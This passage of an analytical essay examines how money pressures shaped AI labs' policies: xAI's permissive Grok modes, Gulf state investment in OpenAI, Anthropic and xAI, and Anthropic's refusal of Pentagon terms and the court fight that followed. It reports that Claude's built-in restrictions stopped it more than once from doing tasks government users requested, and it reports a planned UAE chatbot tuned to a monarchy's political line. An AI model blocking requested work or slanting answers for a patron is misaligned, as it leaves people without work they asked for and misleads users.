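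Musk has said that the government should control military technology. In September 2023 he wrote that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, should stay civilian, while the US government should own and control its military counterpart, Starshield. He called this "the right order of things". An any-lawful-use clause follows naturally from that view. Musk expressed the view before xAI had released a product, but SpaceX was already selling to the Pentagon, so the statement also suited his business.

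Musk's record on weapons is less consistent. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so xAI's agreement could allow uses that the letter opposed. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were competing for the same drone-swarm prize as OpenAI's partners. Musk may have changed his mind as other countries developed such weapons, but his companies' military business was also growing during that time.

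### After the merger with SpaceX

If losses had made xAI permissive, joining a richer company should have made it stricter. The merger with SpaceX was at first a weaker test of this than it appears, because SpaceX had little spare income. By the rough measure used in the table, Starlink's earnings exceeded its capital spending by about $3 billion in 2025, but the rocket business used slightly more. The merged company burned about $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and ended March with $15.9 billion in cash, enough for about five more months at that rate.

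Money became plentiful soon afterwards. In May Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. SpaceX then raised about $85.7 billion in its stock market listing, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Eight days later, SpaceX (2026) announced a $25 billion bond issue.

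In its prospectus of 3 June, issued after the Anthropic deal and twelve days before the listing closed, SpaceX still presented "Spicy" and "Unhinged" as current features that give users "greater flexibility and control", and described Grok's answers as "minimally censored". It kept these modes even though it was warning investors that they could bring lawsuits, drive away advertisers and cause it to lose access to app stores. By then it could earn far more by renting out its computers than it had gained from new subscribers.

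The merger also gave SpaceX a new reason to be careful. Starlink operates in 164 countries and territories and generally needs a licence in each, so a government angry about Grok might retaliate against Starlink. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out SpaceX as a whole or only xAI. Even the possibility makes a scandal riskier for SpaceX. The company kept the modes despite having more money and more to lose, so a need for cash looks like a poor explanation for them. If it had tightened Grok's rules instead, either fear for Starlink or relief from losses might have been the reason.

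The AI business has kept spending heavily since the listing. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the AI business's revenue overtook Starlink's in the third quarter of 2026, helped by computing leases and SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor. Revenue reached $7.56 billion and capital spending $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026). A company can report an operating profit while still burning cash, because most of the cost of a new data centre is deducted from profit only over the following years.

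Musk explains xAI's permissive rules as a matter of free expression. He presents X as a platform for free speech and Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots that he considers censored. When British ministers threatened action over the images in January, he accused them of looking for an excuse for censorship. Free expression is a coherent reason to let adults generate erotica about invented characters, but a weak defence of undressing real people in images without their consent. It also does not explain why Musk wanted to measure the seconds that users spent with Grok.

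There is some evidence that Musk is willing to lose money for his views. In November 2023 he publicly swore at advertisers who had left X after he endorsed an antisemitic post. The following year, revenue at what is now SpaceX's AI business fell by $341 million, or about 12%, which SpaceX's prospectus attributes to lower advertising sales. Other things may also have driven advertisers away, but a chief executive desperate for revenue would have been very unlikely to insult them. Palantir's record contains no comparable case of Karp's beliefs losing the company money.

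Musk can also act on his views without other shareholders' support. According to the prospectus, he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to choose the whole board. SpaceX's new shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike Spicy mode, but they cannot outvote him. At OpenAI, by contrast, investors' objections reportedly helped to stop the erotica plan.

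## Gulf state money in AI labs

Even investors without voting rights can influence a lab that will soon ask them for more money. Gulf governments can also influence labs as customers, because they buy AI models. Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), holds shares in OpenAI through a state-backed investment company. Abu Dhabi officials use OpenAI's models, and a firm controlled by a member of the emirate's ruling family is building a data centre for OpenAI.

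Many people object to Gulf state money because the rulers who control it are unelected and jail their critics. The Pegasus Project also listed Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the buyers of NSO's spyware, so it is reasonable to ask what the two governments might want from an AI lab.

A government's influence over a lab depends on the kind of deal. A government that only owns shares can't demand its money back when the lab displeases it. If it hosts a data centre, it controls the land, power and permits for a building the lab can't move. If it buys models, it may want them for something the lab's usage policy forbids.

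### Amodei's memo

Anthropic made its first decision about Gulf money in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, but a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares. The money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gained no cash.

A year later, on 20 July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees on Slack that the company itself would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message soon leaked to WIRED.

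Amodei began by writing that there was "a truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", at least $100 billion, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). That was almost thirty times the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in its previous round, in March. Without access to this capital, he wrote, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the labs with the best models.

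According to WIRED, Amodei would have preferred every lab to stay out of the Gulf, but the others were already doing more and more business there. He argued that if only Anthropic stayed out, it would fall behind and the money would still go into AI.

Amodei also limited Anthropic to seeking narrow, purely financial investments that gave the investors no leverage over its technology, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. WIRED reported that he still opposed building large training clusters in the region because authoritarian governments could use control of such powerful technology against democracies.

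He acknowledged that these limits did not solve the moral problem. According to The American Bazaar, he said the investments would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought a company could hardly run on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* was only partly right to call the memo a major reversal. Anthropic was now seeking Gulf investors, but it had already let an Abu Dhabi fund buy its shares in 2024, and the memo did not propose taking Saudi money.

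The memo is still unusually good evidence because in it the head of a lab told his own staff that the company needed capital and would therefore take money he would rather have avoided. Hulio reportedly made a similar admission at NSO, but he was about to miss payroll, while Anthropic raised $13 billion about six weeks after the memo. Amodei worried that rivals would outspend Anthropic, so the need for money and competition were almost the same motive. The memo concerned whose money to accept and did not propose new customers or looser rules on use.

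### Which funds invested

Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round that valued the lab at $183 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX followed in February 2026, joining Anthropic's $30 billion round (Combs 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). EnterpriseAM described MGX as one of several co-leaders. The reports do not disclose how much either fund invested or whether it received rights beyond ordinary shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the deals were as purely financial as Amodei had promised.

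MGX now holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MGX's founding partners are Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42, which builds data centres for one of these labs. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

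MGX first backed OpenAI in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024. A year later it bought more shares in a secondary sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The money went to existing shareholders, such as employees, so the purchase didn't help cover OpenAI's cash burn, but it gave MGX a larger interest in the company's success.

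xAI has the widest range of Gulf backers. Kingdom Holding, the company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, invested in 2024. QIA and MGX joined the $20 billion round of January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), which notes that xAI did not disclose how much each investor paid.

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, disclosed that it had invested $3 billion in xAI and become a "significant minority shareholder", according to Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E* (2026). Its stake became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged. At the rate xAI was burning cash in early 2026, $3 billion would have lasted about a month.

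| Lab | Gulf shareholders | Data centres in the Gulf | Supply of models to Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | QIA, MGX, Mubadala's 2024 purchase | None announced with the investments | None announced with the investments |
| OpenAI | MGX | One-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi | Government, business and school use in the UAE |
| xAI | QIA, MGX, Humain, Kingdom Holding | 500 megawatts planned in Saudi Arabia | Grok across Saudi Arabia |

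### Data centres in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

The UAE may help OpenAI more by providing computing capacity than by buying its shares. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power. G42 leads the project, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The cluster is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

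*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost of the one-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion. That equals eight months of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2026 rate. OpenAI will presumably have to pay for the capacity it uses, but it doesn't have to raise all the construction money itself. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres.

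A need for capital is only one explanation for this deal. The US and UAE governments negotiated its framework, and the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the agreement possible. Even a lab with plenty of cash would have had reason to join a project that the White House wanted and that offered scarce power and chips.

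The programme behind the deal, OpenAI for Countries, promotes what OpenAI calls "democratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that people disagree about what that means. The programme's first partner was a monarchy. OpenAI responds that countries will use either American or Chinese AI, and that American AI is better for democracy. This may be true, but it would justify selling to almost any government that China might supply.

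A data centre also makes a lab depend on its host country for many years. OpenAI will rely on the UAE for both electricity and protection at Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. After Iran attacked Gulf states that year and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say officials are now considering air defences, underground buildings and a network of smaller sites for the rest of the campus, though G42 says the work is going to plan.

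In November 2025 xAI announced a framework agreement with Saudi Arabia and Humain to build data centres in the kingdom and sell its models there, with Grok available nationwide. The main site would have at least 500 megawatts of capacity and be xAI's first major computing centre outside the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Humain's $3 billion investment followed within about three months. The short gap suggests that the partners may have discussed the two deals together, but none of the announcements makes one a condition of the other.

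### OpenAI's difficult round and its Abu Dhabi deals

OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 comes closest to testing whether Gulf investment and sales to Gulf governments go together. By early October the company was in talks with MGX and other UAE funds, which might together invest up to $10 billion in a planned $30 billion round. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had no lead investor, who would normally negotiate the valuation, and was presenting its price as fixed.

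By 31 October, OpenAI had cut the target for its funding round to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). On 2 November, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and OpenAI signed four agreements there. On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that a UAE group including MGX was expected to be the round's largest investor, committing billions of dollars. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions.

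The four agreements look ordinary. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one uses OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule. Under another, Mubadala will use AI to look for investments and assess risks. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools. The fourth agreement covers energy.

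Mubadala's position is the most striking because it helped found MGX and is now an OpenAI customer itself. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI signed these contracts because it needed money. The food import pilot was already running when the parties signed, and a five-year agreement takes more than two days to negotiate. OpenAI had also been working with G42 since 2023, when it was under much less pressure to raise money. It might well have signed the same contracts even if investors had been competing to fund it.

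### Influence without a board seat

A small shareholder can still influence a company that expects to need its money again. At OpenAI's reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10 billion would buy about 0.8% of the company, far too little for control, but it would also be half of a $20 billion round. Such an investor doesn't have to make threats, because executives can work out for themselves what might discourage it from investing.

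Amodei accepted this objection in his memo. WIRED reported that he wrote that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf states some soft power and make it harder for Anthropic to refuse their other requests. He thought Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums without such concessions. He planned to see how much money it could get without them, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

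As a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI refused a Gulf government's request, the government's funds withdrew, and OpenAI had to sell $20 billion of shares at a 10% lower price to replace their money. Existing shareholders would lose about $2 billion, ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 award. Under the decision rule above, this potential loss makes the same contract harder to refuse when the customer is also an investor. But the loss is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's value, so a company that cared about the rule behind its refusal could afford it.

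Defenders of Gulf investment argue that minority shares give no control. That is true at SpaceX, which Musk controls, but the argument is weaker for a company that must keep raising money. OpenAI probably has enough cash to survive a failed funding round in 2026, but not enough to last until 2030. Gulf funds will have more influence over it if other investors stay cautious, and less if it can list its shares on good terms. Anthropic has probably depended less on Gulf funds since it listed in November 2026.

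The funds also want partnerships with famous labs, which can make it easier to raise money from other investors. MGX raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors for an AI fund, as Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors for its Saudi data centres, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). A fund that makes political demands may lose its place in a round that many investors want to join.

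MGX's record weakens the other defence, that refusing would hand the money to less careful rivals. MGX invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's acceptance didn't stop MGX from funding the other two, and a refusal probably wouldn't have changed their plans much. Amodei is still right on the narrower point that Anthropic alone would have had less to spend. But every lab can say the same about itself, so the argument leads all of them to accept.

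### Whether the money changed any rules

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI changed its usage policy, or accepted a surveillance use, because of Gulf money. This absence is some evidence that the money did not affect the published policies, since anyone can compare versions, but it is much weaker evidence about secret work, because the contracts are not public.

The closest thing to an adapted rule is a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was developing it with G42 to suit the local dialect, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would make the changes by fine-tuning (further training a finished model), but the details were still unsettled. The public would continue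 to get the global version of ChatGPT, with some content removed where Emirati law required it.

OpenAI published its principles for such local versions on the same day, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It ruled out mass surveillance, persecution and manipulation in every deployment. For ChatGPT and other products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI also promised that local versions would not change "the substance or balance of facts presented", and that it would tell users when the law had caused it to leave something out.

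If OpenAI keeps that second promise, a consumer in Abu Dhabi might get an incomplete answer but would know it was incomplete. It is unclear whether the promise covers a version built for officials, which may not count as a consumer product. Supplying a chatbot that gives civil servants the ruling family's view of a protest without telling them so would be a real concession, even if the chatbot were never used for surveillance.

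Altman was trying to raise a further $50 billion when Albergotti's report appeared, and Abu Dhabi was a likely source, so a financial motive is possible. But OpenAI was also testing a local version for students in Estonia, which is not a source of large investments. Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored content to operate in some countries, and none of them needed Gulf money to cover its costs. Wanting to sell in a country is usually enough to make a technology company follow its speech laws.

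xAI's Saudi agreement is broader and less detailed. In *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), xAI promised a "unified national AI layer" that would supply "every public and private entity" with "advanced decision-making capabilities". Taken literally, that includes the police and the intelligence services. It may be no more than sales language, and the announcement does not mention surveillance. If Saudi security agencies do want to use Grok, xAI will have to decide what to allow them while their government owns shares in its parent company and is its partner in a data centre.

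## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions. It lost its military business, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic is still fighting in court. Anthropic was losing money when it refused, so its decision tests whether a lab that relies on investors will keep a rule when a powerful customer threatens punishment.

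### Military work before the dispute

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it says it was the first leading AI lab to put models on the government's classified networks and has supported American forces since June 2024. That same month it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November 2024 Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude to intelligence and defence agencies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million.

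An appeals court later noted that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses still permitted. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* that the military was also reportedly using Claude to process targeting data in the war with Iran.

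Anthropic had therefore already relaxed its rules for a controversial customer while it was burning cash. A need for money could explain this, but so could competition, because OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use five months before Anthropic announced its exceptions.

### The ultimatum

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put any-lawful-use clauses into its AI contracts. Anthropic's existing contract contained its two exceptions, and the Pentagon wanted them removed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to agree.

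According to Anthropic's lawsuit, officials threatened to exclude it from the defence supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply goods for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would imply that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February and gave a different reason for each exception. It considered today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and thought this use could endanger soldiers and civilians. That objection might disappear as models improve. Anthropic opposed mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights. The surveillance exception covers only Americans, so Anthropic was not objecting to mass surveillance of foreigners.

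On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI reached its replacement agreement within hours. The General Services Administration ended a deal that had made Claude available across the government, and the Treasury said it was cutting ties with Anthropic.

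Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at a nominal price during the transition, writing that he didn't want to deprive soldiers of important tools in the middle of major combat. Anthropic was therefore prepared to support a war at almost no profit while it refused the Pentagon's terms.

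### The government's case

The government argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and voters who disagree can replace the politicians but not Anthropic's managers. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

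The practical version of this argument is that a commander can't plan around software if the supplier's lawyers might object halfway through a mission. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas.

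Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have refused those tasks because of its general training rather than the exceptions. In that case, deleting the exceptions from the contract would not have stopped the refusals, but it would have removed one source of legal arguments during an operation.

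Amodei agreed that the military should make operational decisions and said that the exceptions applied only to broad categories of use. But someone still has to decide whether a particular operation falls into one of those categories. If Anthropic decides, it has a say in operations, and if the Pentagon decides alone, the exceptions depend on the Pentagon's good faith.

The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker reason to stop contractors or civilian agencies from using Claude. In Lawfare, the lawyers Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. They also thought the government could not treat Claude as an urgent threat while continuing to use it for six months. The Pentagon could answer that an army at war needs time to replace even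 a supplier it distrusts. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on one provider.

### Why both sides have won in court

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. One case concerned a defence procurement law and the other a law that covers supply chains across the government, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

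| | Defence procurement law | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Early request to suspend the designation | Granted 26 March | Refused 8 April |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Government can appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

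In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court's majority disagreed about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

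Before the September ruling, the government argued that Anthropic's win in San Francisco didn't help the company in Washington because the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but contractors may use Claude in work for other customers.

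On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the government.

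If the September ruling stands, refusing a contract term will become riskier for every lab that sells to the Pentagon. A lab with plenty of cash could survive losing the contract, but it might still accept the term to avoid losing the military's other suppliers as customers.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic's executives gave the court sworn estimates of the damage in March. The Standard published a Reuters summary of them.

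| Business at risk | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | More than $500 million a year |
| Future sales through a partner that switched to a rival | More than $100 million |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| The whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars |

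The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, also described a customer that had halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute. More than 100 businesses had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large, because it was trying to convince a judge that it needed immediate help. The smaller figures are more reliable because they concern particular customers and contracts. Finance chief Krishna Rao's estimate of multiple billions depended on how many customers would interpret the government's actions most broadly. Hegseth had told contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, but the company said he had no power to order this, and Lin later agreed.

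In April the appeals court called the danger to Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (*US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But the judges also thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

Rao also swore that the government's actions could weaken investors' confidence and would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The decision rule above would count that as a cost of refusing. Anthropic was worth $380 billion at its last funding round, so a 1% fall in that valuation would have cost its shareholders $3.8 billion, or 19 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. A lab that cared only about its next funding round would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

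### Whether Anthropic could afford to refuse

Anthropic had closed its $30 billion funding round two weeks before the deadline. Hayes (2026) reported in *ANTHROPIC’S PENTAGON STANDOFF THREATENS IPO MOMENTUM, WALL STREET WARNS* that the round valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic was spending heavily, but it was in no danger of running out of money.

Anthropic's later accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first, when the dispute took place. At that rate, the $30 billion alone would have covered four and a half years of losses.

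The cash position was probably better still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, puts cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. That figure may cover only day-to-day operations and leave out spending on equipment, but even then it makes a severe cash burn unlikely. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money since it started.

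Anthropic was also short of computing power, so other customers could buy the capacity the Pentagon gave up. Losing the Pentagon's $150 million a year would therefore have cost Anthropic less than that.

Anthropic's refusal isn't evidence that a lab about to run out of money would keep its principles. Unlike NSO, Anthropic has never been about to miss payroll, and its ample funding made refusing much easier.

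But funding doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to refuse. OpenAI, which had more new money, and xAI, which had a much shorter runway, both agreed to terms that Anthropic rejected.

Conviction better explains the difference. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy had always ruled out both uses and that the Pentagon had accepted this. It kept to that position after officials threatened a punishment that could cost it far more than the contract.

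Anthropic's legal form may also have helped. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Since the company went public, its founders have also held a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (*AMENDMENT NO. 1 TO FORM S-1 REGISTRATION STATEMENT*, 2026), so new shareholders who want the Pentagon's business back can't outvote them.

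### Revenue after the refusal

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the end of May. That month it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, two and a half times its value before the dispute. The dispute evidently did not deter investors for long, despite Rao's warning.

The quarterly figures below are in billions of dollars. Rijo gives the exact amounts for the second and third quarters, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

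| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | –1.7 | +1.0 | –0.6 |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took about 20 hours to earn the $150 million it had expected to lose from Pentagon contracts. It would have taken less than three days to earn the $500 million of public-sector business.

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic still blamed the designation for billions of dollars in lost business. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. The company has grown rapidly, and its accounts show no obvious sign of damage on that scale, but it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

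The third-quarter loss had other causes. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition and customers' disappointment with some of Anthropic's models. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), four times a full year of the Pentagon revenue at risk.

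Anthropic's net losses were much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of that is a non-cash charge like the one in OpenAI's 2025 accounts. Anthropic recorded the charge because its convertible notes became more valuable as the company did.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Investors bought about $81 billion of its shares when it went public in November, the Associated Press reported. But Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

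These commitments could make a future refusal harder, because a designation that scared away large businesses would do more harm if growth had already stalled.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protections in their contracts. It also told investors that the government's attitude towards it could reduce revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

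These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is, because a company preparing to list its shares describes almost everything that might go wrong, partly to protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic's list of risks was about 94 pages long. The warnings do show that eight months after the dispute began, when Anthropic was growing quickly, its lawyers still thought the dispute could affect sales.

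Anthropic has also tried to stay useful to the US government. It has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. At an average of $50 million a year, that is a small expense if it improves relations with a government that can block Anthropic's sales, though Anthropic may simply believe in the research.

### Whether refusing was good for business

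A cynical explanation is that Anthropic refused because it expected to gain customers and staff. It markets itself as the careful AI company, and a public fight over surveillance and autonomous weapons was good publicity for that image. The surge in Claude downloads on the weekend after the refusal fits this explanation.

Replacing the Pentagon revenue would not have taken many new users. At $20 a month, 625,000 extra subscribers would bring in $150 million a year, while making up for a loss of $2 billion would take more than eight million. Anthropic has not said how many of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend became paying customers or stayed, so it isn't possible to tell whether new subscriptions covered either amount.

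Companies and other organisations provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), and in March some of them were worried. A bank that buys Claude for thousands of employees cares whether the government might interfere with its supplier, and it may have defence contractors as clients. Hayes reported concern that businesses would pause their projects until the dispute was resolved. Revenue later grew, so either most customers stayed or new ones more than replaced those who left. The refusal may not have attracted the new customers, since demand for coding assistants was growing very fast anyway.

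The refusal may also help Anthropic recruit. AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer, and some OpenAI employees had wanted their own company to take Anthropic's position. A reputation for keeping such promises could be worth more than a military contract if it attracts even a few of the best researchers. No published data show whether more people applied to Anthropic or fewer left after February.

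Within two weeks, executives told a court under oath that the refusal could cost Anthropic billions, which suggests that it wasn't a calculated marketing decision. They may have exaggerated, but Anthropic had little reason to expect that a burst of downloads would outweigh losing the government, its contractors and nervous businesses as customers. The refusal may have been profitable without Anthropic planning it.

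### Other customers and uses Anthropic has turned away

Anthropic had enforced its ban on domestic surveillance before the Pentagon challenged it. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the ban had led the company to decline requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies, and that this had annoyed White House officials. The value of that business is unknown, but the refusals matter because they came five months before the ultimatum, when turning down surveillance work brought Anthropic little publicity.

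In the same month, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, including their subsidiaries abroad. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been 4% of it. Relative to the company's size, that would have been more than the Pentagon contracts were worth five months later.

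Like Palantir's refusal to work with China, the ban had commercial advantages. It pleased officials in Washington and made it harder for Chinese rivals to study Claude. But Anthropic, unlike Palantir, has said how much revenue it gave up, and the amount was noticeable. Amodei cited the loss when he refused the Pentagon's terms, as proof that Anthropic put American security ahead of sales.

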